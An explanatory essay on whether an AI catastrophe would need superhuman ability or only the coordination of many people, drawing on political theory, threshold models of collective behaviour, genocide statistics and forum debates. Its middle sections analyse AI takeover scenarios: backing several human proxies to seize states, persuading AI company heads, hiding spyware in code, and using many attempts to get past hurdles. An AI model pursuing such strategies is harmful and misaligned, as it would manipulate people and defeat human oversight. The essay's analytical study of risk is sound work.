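# Does an AI catastrophe require superhuman ability, or only the coordination of many people?

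## The question and the terms it turns on

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Some point to dictators such as Hitler and Stalin, who had only human abilities but whose orders led to the deaths of millions. If human abilities were enough for them, an AI might not have to be smarter than people to be as dangerous. But the dictators did almost none of the killing themselves. They relied on soldiers, policemen, party officials and clerks, and an AI would have to find people like that or a way to do without them.

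The dispute often conflates two questions. The first is whether a human-level agent that is unusually skilled with language is a useful model of the threat from AI. The second is whether the size of a catastrophe depends on the ability of the agent behind it or on how many others that agent gets to act together.

Someone could believe that the number of people a dictator coordinated explains nearly all of the death toll, and still think the dictator is a poor model of AI, because an AI might not need people or because people might not follow a machine. Ability and coordination can also overlap, since getting others to act together is itself a skill.

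### What a model of the threat is for

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet consists of a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. A model of the AI threat is useful if it helps people fill in those triplets and decide what to guard against.

By that standard the dictator model is at least definite. It describes political scenarios in which an AI, or a human proxy (a person who seeks or holds power on behalf of an AI), gathers supporters, gains an office or an army, and gives orders. We can judge how likely these attempts are to succeed from the historical record of people who tried the same thing and mostly failed. The defences are the ones countries already keep against demagogues, such as courts, elections and a divided command over police and army. If the model is wrong, though, the scenarios, the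 likelihood estimates and the defences will all be wrong too, and defenders will be guarding against a political takeover when the danger comes by a route no demagogue ever had.

*How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an essay on an internet forum, uses the human comparison more carefully. It lists the obstacles that have kept any person from taking over the world and checks whether each would also hinder an AI of human ability. Some would, such as people's tendency to join forces against anyone who gains too much advantage, which they could also do against an AI. A merely human-level AI that killed everyone would also have to keep the electricity running and replace its own broken hard drives. Other obstacles would not apply. Ambition exhausts people, and any of them can die in a car accident, whereas an AI that can copy itself is much harder to get rid of. The essay is one person's reasoning,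 without data, but the method seems right. The comparison may hold for one obstacle and fail for another, so judging it as a whole is not very useful.

### Human-level, superhuman, persuasive

A human-level AI has planning, knowledge and social skill within the range of capable people, though its operators may copy it or run it faster. That range is wide, and a commenter on the forum essay objected that abilities differ enormously even among the top one per cent of people. Real systems are also uneven. According to the essay, advanced AI will probably be far above people at some tasks even if it is below them at others. "Human-level" is therefore an idealisation, useful for asking what an AI could do without being more intelligent than capable people.

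Superhuman ability means performance beyond the best people at a task, and the word covers three different advantages:

- *Quality*: the work is better than any person could produce, however long they took.
- *Speed*: the work is no better, but it takes minutes where a person would need weeks.
- *Number*: many copies work at once, each of them no better or faster than a person.

An AI that writes ten thousand decent speeches in an hour surpasses every human speechwriter in speed and quantity, but not necessarily in quality. For that, it would have to write a speech that moves an audience the best human speech could not. Someone who claims that an AI "no cleverer than a person" could be as dangerous as a dictator rules out only superhuman quality. The AI could still be superhuman in speed or quantity, and much disagreement arises because people don't say so.

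Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, without force or payment. Rhetorical skill is the ability to persuade through speech or writing, as distinct from the influence that comes from office, money, organisation or fame. This distinction is hard to apply to the past because most remembered orators also had several of those advantages.

Coordination is getting many agents to act together, each relying on the others to do their part. A speaker can persuade a million people that the government should fall without coordinating them, and they may all stay at home because each expects to be alone in the street. Coordination can also happen with little persuasion. An army can hold a line even if few of its soldiers care about the war, as long as each trusts the others to stay.

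"Catastrophe" also needs defining, because writers use it for at least four outcomes. A mass-death catastrophe kills millions but leaves humanity able to recover. In the seizure of a state, a person, a group or an AI gains decisive control of one country, perhaps with little bloodshed. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's collective control over their future, whether or not they die. Extinction is the death of everyone. In the forum essay, "taking over the world" means that an AI has sole control over the future and humans no longer have any, which is disempowerment. The essay's author remarks that people often take the phrase to mean killing all humans.

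Dictators have seized states and caused mass death, but none has ended humanity's control of its future or caused human extinction. The historical record is therefore direct evidence about two of the four outcomes, and anyone who uses it to argue about disempowerment or extinction is extrapolating.

### Why one person can rule many

People have long wondered how one person with an ordinary body can command millions. La Boétie, a French student of about eighteen, addressed the question in 1548 in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (English translation 1942). He observed that the tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, and that his subjects supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. His remedy was for them to stop serving: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." Nobody needs to attack the tyrant, he argued, because he will fall once people stop supporting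 him.

La Boétie also thought that four or five men close to the ruler keep the country in bondage, and that guards and weapons matter less than they seem to. In his account, some six hundred people profit under these men and maintain six thousand more, whom they put in charge of provinces and finances. Below the six thousand are a hundred thousand, and even millions, who all have some gain, large or small, that depends on the ruler.

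The Scottish philosopher Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have more force than their governors, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of the harshest military despotism. A Roman emperor might rule unarmed subjects by force, but he could lead his own guards only through what they believed. The beliefs Hume had in mind were that the government serves the general interest, that the ruler has a right to power, and that property rights deserve respect.

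Hume's argument that power rests on opinion also covers rule by fear. A tyrant's own bodily force reaches "but a small way", and the rest of his power depends on our own opinion "or on the presumed opinion of others". A subject may detest the ruler and still obey because he presumes that the policeman will obey, and the policeman presumes the same of his colleagues. La Boétie's remedy, which is to resolve to serve no more and so be freed at once, leaves this out. A subject who does this alone is imprisoned. Withdrawing consent works when many people do it together and expect each other to, so disobedience is a coordination problem, just as obedience is.

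In *On violence*, the political theorist Arendt (1969) defined power as the human ability to act in concert. It belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together. Violence relies on implements and, up to a point, does not need many people. The extreme form of power is "All against One", and the extreme form of violence is "One against All", which is impossible without instruments. She argued that even a ruler whose chief tool is torture needs a secret police and its informers. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, but in her account the masters stayed in control because they were organised and stood by one another. A government's advantage in weapons is overwhelming only while its soldiers are prepared to fire them, and in the Hungarian revolution the arms changed hands within hours.

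Part of this is true by definition. Max Weber, whom Arendt quotes, defined power as any chance to assert one's will against resistance, and by that definition a lone gunman has plenty of it. Arendt grants that violence can always destroy power. The rest is the factual claim that nobody has yet had weapons that could hold down a population without willing helpers. She thought one development, robot soldiers, could change this by letting one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. The same exception applies to the arguments of Hume and La Boétie, which depend on the ruler's enforcers having opinions and being able to withdraw their support.

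### The same instigator in two crowds

If obedience rests on what each person expects of the others, it should be able to collapse suddenly, and small differences should sometimes have large effects. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) explains how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. In his model, each person joins an action once a certain number of others have joined. That number is the person's threshold, the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them. In a riot, the main drawback is the risk of arrest, which falls as more people join.

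Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs at least two people to be rioting already. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a "demented troublemaker" watched by solid citizens in the second, even though the crowds differ only by one step in one person's threshold.

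The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below *x*, and *r*(*t*) the share that has joined by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the process stops at the first level where *F*(*r*) = *r*, where those who have joined are too few to bring in anyone else.

The effect does not depend on such evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also gave the 100 people thresholds in a bell curve around an average of 25 and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rose towards 12.2, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just past that point, it jumped to nearly 100. Chance has a similar effect. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, about half the time the crowd will lack either the instigator or the one person who would have followed him, leaving one rioter or none.

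Friendships also affect whether people join. Suppose a man will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of the 100 people there are rioting. If they are all strangers, he stays out. If 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and he counts each friend twice, the share he responds to becomes 63 out of 120, and he joins.

The two squares bear on the question about dictators. The instigator is identical in both, so his ability explains none of the difference between one rioter and a hundred. The model can include rhetorical skill as the power to lower other people's thresholds, but the effect of that skill still depends on the crowd. In the second square, a speaker who lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1 gets a full riot with almost no effort. In a square where everyone except the instigator has a threshold of 50, a brilliant speaker could lower all those thresholds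 to 30 and still have one rioter. An observer who saw only the outcomes would wrongly conclude that the first speaker was more skilled.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each incident has a one in ten chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one incident has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten incidents has only about a 35 per cent chance. A commenter on the forum essay argued much the same about AI, saying that chance would probably stop a single ambitious human-level system, but that one out of a thousand might succeed.

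Granovetter did not test the model on real crowds, and later simulations narrow its conclusion. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who occasionally act against their own thresholds, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. They used the bell curve at its critical spread. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds of 100 rioted almost to the last person and the rest failed. With the small errors added, the crowds converged on full participation within 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody joined too early and prompted others to follow. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable, while groups of 1,000 tipped even faster. In some crowds with too few instigators, a stray act was enough to start the action. The model's extreme sensitivity to one person is therefore partly a product of small groups and perfectly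 consistent people, and a large crowd that is close to moving may not need a particular instigator.

Granovetter suggested applying this kind of model to the spread of Nazi party membership in Weimar Germany, with thresholds for joining the party instead of for rioting. Writers on AI draw four conclusions from such history. Some hold that an AI that is good with words but no cleverer than a person is a fair model of the threat, because dictators and prophets also had ordinary minds. Others answer that mass killing needs the cooperation of a great many people, and that this need protects us. A third group thinks that only superhuman ability would make an AI a danger to everyone. A fourth expects copies of AI to replace the soldiers, officials and clerks every ruler so far has needed.

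## The argument that dictators needed only ordinary minds and words

The argument that an AI could cause a catastrophe with no more than human ability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people with ordinary human abilities have seized states or caused millions of deaths.
2. They did so chiefly by getting other people to act.
3. An AI could get people to act as well as they did.
4. Therefore an AI could seize a state or cause millions of deaths without superhuman ability.

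"Ordinary" here means within the range of capable people, not average. The opening premise is hard to deny in that sense, since every dictator so far has been human. But dictators have taken over states that already existed. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* pointed out that empires grow over centuries from the actions of millions of people, and that there is no ready-made post of dictator of the Earth. Going from seizing a state to disempowerment would therefore take a further step.

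La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two hands and so depends on other people to act for him. Dictators got people to act through wages, promotions, threats and inherited chains of command as well as speeches, so the claim that they did it with words is much stronger than the claim that they worked through others. An AI that could match a dictator's speeches would not necessarily have his payroll or his police.

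### Whether a persuader needs a body

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in his 2015 essay *No Physical Substrate, No Problem* that a program on a server could get people to do terrible things, which many people doubt. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post that collects replies to this doubt, credits Karl von Wendt with the reply that if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade a country on his own.

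The post assumes an AI that matches human experts at writing, psychology, politics and most other mental work. Its author avoids assuming superintelligence (a mind far more intelligent than any human) because many readers would reject that assumption. The AI is still superhuman in some ways, since it can copy itself quickly and process data faster than people.

Von Wendt's reply shows that a ruler does not need his own muscles to use force, but a dictator's body still helps him in other ways. His officers can meet him, judge whether he keeps his promises, and expect him to be there next year to reward them. An AI would need some substitute for this, most obviously a human proxy.

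Alexander (2016), in *Superintelligence FAQ*, instead used Hitler to argue that a superintelligence could gain power through persuasion. Alexander granted that a single human among lions, with no materials for building anything, would be torn to pieces however clever he was, but a superintelligence would have a whole civilisation of people and machines to manipulate. He thought people wrongly imagine AI as brilliant at technology but clueless about other people. Persuasion is a skill too, and Hitler used his oratory and his understanding of people's prejudices to take over a continent. Alexander saw no reason to expect a superintelligence, which would be far more skilled, to do worse.

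He called Hitler a lower bound on how bad superintelligent persuaders could be. For programmers, his lower bound was Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified person who posted Bitcoin's design to a cryptography forum, kept a store of coins and became a multibillionaire on paper. Even that example depends on coordination, since the coins would have been worthless if nobody else had used them.

A lower bound lets us infer that because a person managed something, a far more able agent could too. This inference fails for a human-level AI, which is not more able than the person. Anyone who applies the Hitler comparison to such an AI has to show separately that it could persuade as well as Hitler did and find an audience as receptive as his.

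Finding an audience may be the easier part. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander considers locking an AI in a cave with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. He answers that nobody would gain anything from such an AI. People build AIs for their advice, and once a company manufactures a cancer drug that the AI designed, the AI affects millions of people while still confined to the cave.

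*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. That scenario relies on scientific ability that no dictator had, so their example is not evidence for it.

### A portfolio of human proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, describes in more detail how an AI might repeat what the dictators did. The author expects a superintelligence to have much faster routes to power, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, but sets them aside to ask how little persuasive power would be enough. In the post's scenario, the AI chooses several human proxies and helps each of them try to take over a nation. Most fail, and the AI shifts its support to those who make progress.

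One objection is that even Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte were limited by the people around them. The author thinks those limits were too weak to matter. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI that wanted to do without humans could have its human proxy order the infrastructure it needed, and AI surveillance would make it harder for officials to disobey the proxy.

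A commenter asked what an AI would do with such power if it could not keep a civilisation running without people. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could do this, and only then take over. The reply adds the missing step between seizing a state and disempowering people, but that step depends on the robots working, which persuasion cannot guarantee.

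Dictators may also have been lucky, in which case an AI could not plan on repeating their success. The author answers that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could wait too. It could also help destabilise a society, as Lenin advised revolutionaries to do. The author expects AI to cause a crisis anyway, through unemployment if nothing else.

The author argues that dictators were more than lucky, because open, calculated ambition for power is rare in the population and much more common among dictators. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, although the author concedes that Bonaparte seems to have been more of an opportunist. This shows that ambition helps, but not that it usually succeeds. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in ten million becomes a dictator, that one in ten thousand has this kind of ambition,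 and that half of all dictators have it. An ambitious person would then be 5,000 times likelier than average to become a dictator, but the chance would still be only one in 2,000.

The AI would also need followers. The author admits that religions find adults hard to convert and have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and adoption by rulers. An AI could target children instead, as religions have, and a god that answers prayers should attract converts more easily. The author's main evidence is "AI psychosis", a popular name for cases in which people develop delusions during long exchanges with chatbots. Some of these people have wrecked their lives only to feel important or special.

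Those cases show that chatbots can harm some people, who the author concedes are probably more mentally ill than average. They don't show that an AI can steer such people towards a goal of its choosing, or that hundreds of them would rely on one another to carry out a plan, both of which a political movement needs.

The author suspects that an AI would start by trying to win over the heads of AI companies. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and like anyone they are biased towards things they helped to create. Winning over one of them could help the AI more than winning over a crowd. The company's models write code that runs almost everywhere, so the AI could hide spyware in it, and the company's chat services reach almost a billion people, whom the AI could then try to persuade.

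This plan relies on capturing an existing organisation instead of building a mass movement. After the first success, most of the work is hacking and concealment, and persuasion matters less. The executive's engineers, security staff and directors would also have to go along with the plan or fail to notice it.

Throughout the post, the AI is a superintelligence. The author limits only its persuasiveness, so its planning, understanding of politics and judgement about which proxies to back are still far above ours. The author's argument that a smarter agent needs less luck depends on those other abilities. If the post is right, it puts a lower bound on how persuasive a superintelligence would have to be, but it doesn't show that a human-level mind would be enough.

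Some of the plan would still work for a human-level AI. Its copies could back many proxies at once and would not age while waiting for a crisis. One commenter imagined a likeable but not especially clever AI with several talented people attached to it. Five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trusted one another because they all trusted the same AI, might achieve a good deal. The commenter added that the young technical people best suited to such a group seem unusually resistant to growing fond of an AI.

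### How persuasive an AI could become

Claims about AI persuasion range from selling cars to controlling minds. One forum writer has sorted them into five levels:

1. *Subhuman*: less persuasive than a reasonably good salesman or someone in your personal life.
2. *Ordinary human*: about as persuasive as the best salesman at a local car dealership.
3. *Charismatic leader*: as persuasive as anyone in history, and able to give people a cause to which they devote their lives.
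4. *Hypnotic*: much more powerful than any human persuader, but still limited in what it can make people do.
5. *Arbitrary control*: able to make people do anything their bodies are capable of.

The hypnotic level comes in two forms. In the first, the AI is only as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders, but talks to a great many people at once and adapts what it says to each. In the second, it uses methods nobody understands to make people do things they would never normally do. The writer thinks the first form might be possible and would be surprised by anything beyond it.

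That ceiling is superhuman only in the number of conversations, because no single conversation would be more persuasive than the best human could manage. Someone could therefore accept the argument from dictators and still reject the idea of words that nobody can resist.

An AI may not get even that far. Much human persuasion is a kind of trade, and an AI has no money, social standing or physical companionship to offer unless someone provides them. People also know they are talking to an AI and can end the conversation. Early cinema audiences ducked when a filmed train came towards them, but as films improved, audiences still didn't run for the exits, because they knew they were in a cinema. Personalisation may not add much, since advertisers and religions already tailor their messages to different groups. However, an AI that gave excellent advice, or ran a company or government very well,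 could win trust without being eloquent.

Commenters on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also disagreed about how soon superhuman persuasion might arrive. One suspected that it would come long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution has worked on persuasion for a very long time and hardly at all on mathematics. Another thought that an AI able to simulate a person accurately could test arguments on the simulation and use whichever worked best. A third doubted that arguments matter so much, because the cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games, and because the same words have a different effect from a large, frightening man than from a small child or an AI.

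A more basic objection is that charisma depends on the situation. On this view, Germans were already looking for someone like Hitler, and another man might have filled the role. Rasputin had influence over the Russian tsar and tsarina largely because they believed he could heal their sick son, and he did not win over the men who murdered him. Steve Jobs was famous for getting people to do what he wanted, but his gift had little effect outside selling computers and phones. If charisma works like this, a thousand copies of Mao would not produce a thousand revolutions. Similarly, Granovetter's instigator set off a riot in one crowd but not in the other.

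The objection weakens the premise that an AI could get people to act as effectively as the dictators did, because the dictators succeeded in places that suited them. But if success depends on the fit between a speaker and a situation, an AI with many copies could try many speakers in many situations and see which ones attracted followers. This would require patience and numbers more than exceptional eloquence.

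### The efficient market for power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a debate with a friend, who argued that there is roughly an "efficient market for power". The phrase comes from the idea that nobody can reliably beat the stock market, because other traders have already acted on any advantage that is easy to find. The friend added that a hacker can take control of a computer suddenly, but when a society is attacked, people notice strange events, adapt and push back.

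*How dangerous is human-level AI?* explains why such a market would stop anyone from taking over the world. Ambitious people quickly seize each new opportunity, so no single person gets enough of them to pull far ahead. Anyone who seizes one usually needs helpers, who want a share of the gains. A human-level AI would have the same difficulty. If one such system exists, others probably do too, and these rivals may already have taken the opportunities that AI created.

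The persuasion post's author replied that if powerful historical figures could gain power, so could a superintelligence. Their success doesn't refute the idea that the market for power is efficient, because an efficient stock market also makes some people rich, as long as nobody could have reliably picked them in advance. Showing that the market for power is inefficient would require finding people who could predictably win it. The author accepts that something like an efficient market has existed, but argues that it has failed against political geniuses in troubled times. But people are usually called political geniuses after they win, so the label doesn't show that their victories were predictable.

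A better reply is that an AI could back a portfolio of proxies. Backing more candidates doesn't make any one of them more likely to win, but if the AI needs only one winner, every extra attempt improves its chances. An AI with many copies also risks only one copy and some money on each attempt, whereas a person who tries to seize a state risks prison or death. But rivals could use AI in the same way. One commenter predicted that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power, leaving it more evenly spread.

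### A thousand hurdles, a thousand attempts

Dictators prove that a person can seize a state, but we can't tell from them how likely that is, because people remember the winners far better than the thousands who had similar ambitions and failed. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* guessed that if Vladimir Putin could replay his career a hundred times from the age of thirty, he might reach the top only once. The commenter also suggested that one ambitious AI in a thousand might succeed, assuming a thousand obstacles that each had a 1 per cent chance of stopping an attempt.

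The arithmetic is easy to check if the obstacles are independent. An attempt that faces *n* hurdles, each with a chance *q* of stopping it, succeeds with probability

*p* = (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

and the chance that at least one of *m* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With a thousand hurdles at 1 per cent each, one attempt has a 0.004 per cent chance of success, or about one in 23,000. A thousand independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 4 per cent. That is a thousand times better, but failure is still far more likely. The result depends heavily on the number of hurdles:

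| Hurdles, each with a 1% chance of stopping an attempt | One attempt | Ten independent attempts | 1,000 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | almost certain |
| 500 | 0.7% | 6% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 4% |

Nobody knows which row of the table describes seizing a modern state, let alone the world. But the table shows why waiting for a crisis might help. If a war or an economic collapse removed 900 of the 1,000 hurdles, the chance that a single attempt succeeds would rise from almost zero to more than one in three.

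A modest improvement in skill can raise the chance of success as much as many extra attempts would. An agent that halved the risk of failure at each of the thousand hurdles, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, would succeed about 0.7 per cent of the time. That is roughly 150 times the original chance, or about what the less skilled agent would achieve with 150 attempts.

But attempts by copies of one AI would not be independent, because the copies would share blind spots and investigators who exposed one proxy could be led to the others. If all thousand attempts succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would fall back to 0.004 per cent, the same as for one attempt. If they fell into ten groups whose members succeeded or failed together, they would count as ten attempts. Suppose instead that all the attempts face the same 500 hurdles, where anything that stops one stops them all, and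 each faces another 500 of its own. The chance of at least one success is then about 0.7 per cent instead of 4.

The same model can include society's reaction to failed attempts. If people learn to add one more hurdle after each failure, the AI's chance of ever succeeding never rises above about 0.4 per cent, however many attempts it makes. If the AI instead learns to remove one hurdle after each failure, its chance of having succeeded at least once reaches 50 per cent after about 500 attempts.

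## The view that mass killing needs many helpers, and that this protects us

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that anyone who wants to kill a great many people needs help, and that most people will refuse to give it. He made this argument in *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 essay on his blog The Technium that he later updated to cover AI. Kelly thinks the film villain who invents a death ray in a hidden lair and runs it alone is absurd on practical grounds. He says that one person has a hard enough time keeping three computers and a network going, and that the villain's electronic door would probably crash once a month.

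Kelly claims that the power of an individual to kill others has not increased over time. He calls this a theorem, but it is a generalisation from history. Weapons experts told him that one person could kill several hundred enemies with a weapon that one person can operate. Long ago, one person could kill that many with fire or poison, or by sinking a boat, and machine guns and drones give similar results. In the earlier version of the essay, Kelly admitted that he had not searched news reports for counterexamples and asked readers to send him any. The updated version adds that nobody on Wikipedia's long list of rampage killers killed more than 100 people.

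This evidence is weak, but a single person who had killed thousands without help would refute the claim, and Kelly has found nobody who did.

He gives two reasons for the pattern. People are hard to kill, and killing more of them at once is more complex and takes more cooperation. The people whose skills or money the plan needs may also object to it. Someone developing a biological weapon, for instance, would have to keep testing it without killing himself or his family. Kelly thinks this would take many clever people and a lot of money, which come with "built in forces acting against the idea".

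The formula for hurdles in the previous section applies to helpers too. If each helper has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan, a group of five would keep it secret about 95 per cent of the time, while somebody in a group of 1,000 would almost certainly expose it. But this protects us only if the plan needs secrecy, and governments often don't need it.

### Deaths per participant

Kelly suspects that his theorem also holds for teams. To test this, he divides the number of people killed in an event by the number who took part in the killing. If that ratio could never exceed 200, killing a million people would require at least 5,000 participants.

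His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which 19 hijackers killed about 3,000 people, and the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He puts the deaths from the bombings at between 100,000 and 400,000, and compares them with the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bombs. He concedes that it is hard to say who counts as part of a team.

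Researchers have tried to count the killers in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, Straus (2004) interviewed 210 convicted prisoners who had confessed. He asked how many people had joined the attack they took part in and how many *cellules*, the country's smallest administrative units, those people came from. The average was 22 attackers per cellule. He multiplied this by the roughly 5,850 cellules where he judged that genocide had occurred, which gave about 129,000 people. After adding soldiers and militiamen, allowing for people who joined on other days, and making a small reduction for places with few attacks, he estimated that there were between 175,000 and 210,000 perpetrators.

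Later work mostly supports a number close to Straus's. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) matched records from about 1.6 million trials in Rwanda's community courts and estimated that the courts had found between 229,000 and 234,000 people guilty of violent offences. Some other estimates are two or three times higher than Straus's.

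| Event | Who counts as a participant | Participants | Deaths | Deaths per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | The attacker | 1 | Up to several hundred | Up to several hundred |
| 11 September 2001 | The hijackers | 19 | About 3,000 | About 160 |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The Manhattan Project's workforce | 130,000 | 100,000–400,000 | 0.8–3 |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The crews of the two bombers | About 25 | 100,000–400,000 | 4,000–16,000 |
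| Rwanda, 1994 | Everyone who joined an attack on civilians | 175,000–210,000 | At least 500,000 | At least 2.4–2.9 |

The two rows for the atomic bombings describe the same deaths, but one ratio is about 5,000 times the other. Kelly's conclusion depends on the lower ratio, and he counts participants inconsistently. For the bombings, he includes the people who built the weapon. For 11 September, he starts from the hijackers and notes that including their leaders and supporters would make the ratio much lower, but he leaves out everyone who designed and built the airliners. If only the attackers count in both cases, deaths per attacker rise from about 160 with hijacked planes to at least 4,000 with atomic bombs, so technology made each attacker far deadlier.

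Kelly could reply that the Manhattan Project, unlike the aircraft industry, set out to make a weapon. That is a fair reason to count the bomb's builders when asking how hard it is to create a new weapon. But the builders only have to cooperate once. After that, whoever wants to use the weapon needs the people who guard, carry and release it, and there may be very few of them.

The example of the bomber crews undermines the extension of the theorem to teams. It doesn't refute the theorem about individuals, because 25 airmen could not have obtained two atomic bombs without a government and an air force. Our safety depends less on how many people contribute to a killing than on how many could stop it by refusing, and these numbers can be very different.

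A small share of perpetrators can also do most of the killing, which an average does not show. Straus's interviewees admitted to killing 0.7 people each on average, and many of those who joined an attack killed nobody. He gave an illustration with 200,000 perpetrators and 500,000 deaths. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed 0.7 people each, they would account for only a quarter of the deaths. The other 20,000, who were soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous killers, would have killed about 19 people each. Straus doubted the exact figures but thought the pattern was probably right. Human Rights Watch, in its 1999 account of the genocide, also warned against any simple formula, because some soldiers fired machine guns into crowds while some groups with clubs jointly killed a single person.

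### Helpers who do not refuse

Kelly's argument also needs cooperation to bring enough resistance to stop the killing. In the two deadliest events in the table, it didn't.

Some of the people who worked on the atomic bomb objected to how the government planned to use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the physicist Leo Szilard argued unsuccessfully for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area instead of dropping it on a city. Many of the scientists had justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany's defeat.

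In Rwanda, about 200,000 people joined the killing within roughly 100 days, after officials, militias and radio broadcasters had called on them to take part. Straus estimates that they made up between 14 and 17 per cent of adult Hutu men. Only one of the prisoners in his sample said he had attacked alone. Most Hutu adults took no part, but this did not prevent the genocide. The killers also murdered Hutu who refused to join in, so resisting alone could be fatal. La Boétie overlooked this problem when he advised people to stop serving the tyrant.

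Kelly accepts that whole countries sometimes decide to kill, which he calls war. He suspects the number of deaths per killer in war is falling, but he hasn't calculated it. Even if he is right, the falling ratio offers little reassurance, because a government can conscript more people.

The need for helpers therefore protects us well against a small group that has to hide, but much less against a government that can give orders and punish refusal. An AI that advised a terrorist cell would face the kind of resistance Kelly describes, while an AI whose human proxy led a state would face less, although it would first have to get the proxy into power.

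### Intelligence and power

Kelly's lone genius fails, however clever he is, because he has nobody to help him. Several writers similarly argue that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, which hardly anyone would accept. Stalin got his way because millions of people carried out his orders, and a cleverer man without his position could not have done the same.

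In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They think people are powerful mainly because of their technology. Our ancestors had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years but could do little to the planet. They see AI as one more tool, which people can and should keep under their control, and expect its largest effects on society to take decades.

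Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distinguish capability from power, but a capable AI could still gain power, because people have good reason to give useful systems access to computers, money and staff. How much power it gains depends on what people give it and how well they supervise it. They expect adoption to be slow, but that forecast could be wrong.

Adam Elkus is more doubtful that intelligence can easily be turned into power. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in *The New Atlantis*, he borrows the idea of friction from the military theorist Clausewitz. Friction is everything that goes wrong when someone carries out a plan, such as false reports and broken machines, and its greatest source is other people. Elkus complains that in stories about AI taking over, only the humans encounter friction. The AI in these stories has no body and depends on people for everything, yet they somehow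 do exactly what its plan requires.

His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely in secret and pushed his advisers aside, so he relied on a few people to tell him how Ukrainians would respond. Everyone in the chain from informants to senior officers was afraid to contradict him, and each person told the next what they wanted to hear. A far more intelligent leader would have had the same trouble if all his information came from people with reasons to mislead him.

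Elkus adds that people are good at cheating machines. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to make the software that managed them raise prices, and much of the data on the internet comes from fake users and fake clicks. Despite enormous resources, American public health agencies could not get much of the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Elkus thinks that hucksters would in turn manipulate an AI that tried to manipulate humanity. He grants that none of this decisively refutes the scenarios he criticises.

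Friction is a good reason to doubt elaborate plans in which thousands of people must each react as the AI predicts. It is a weaker reason to expect safety from mass death, because a plan can fail and still be a catastrophe for everyone else. Putin's plan for a quick victory in Ukraine failed, but the army still invaded when he ordered it to, and a great many people died. Conquering a country takes accurate information and willing collaborators, while destroying things takes much less of either.

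The idea that people get most of their power from tools also raises a difficulty, since a destructive enough tool might then give one person, or one AI, the power that used to take an army.

### Easy nuclear weapons

In 1933, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs. Scientists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had instead discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

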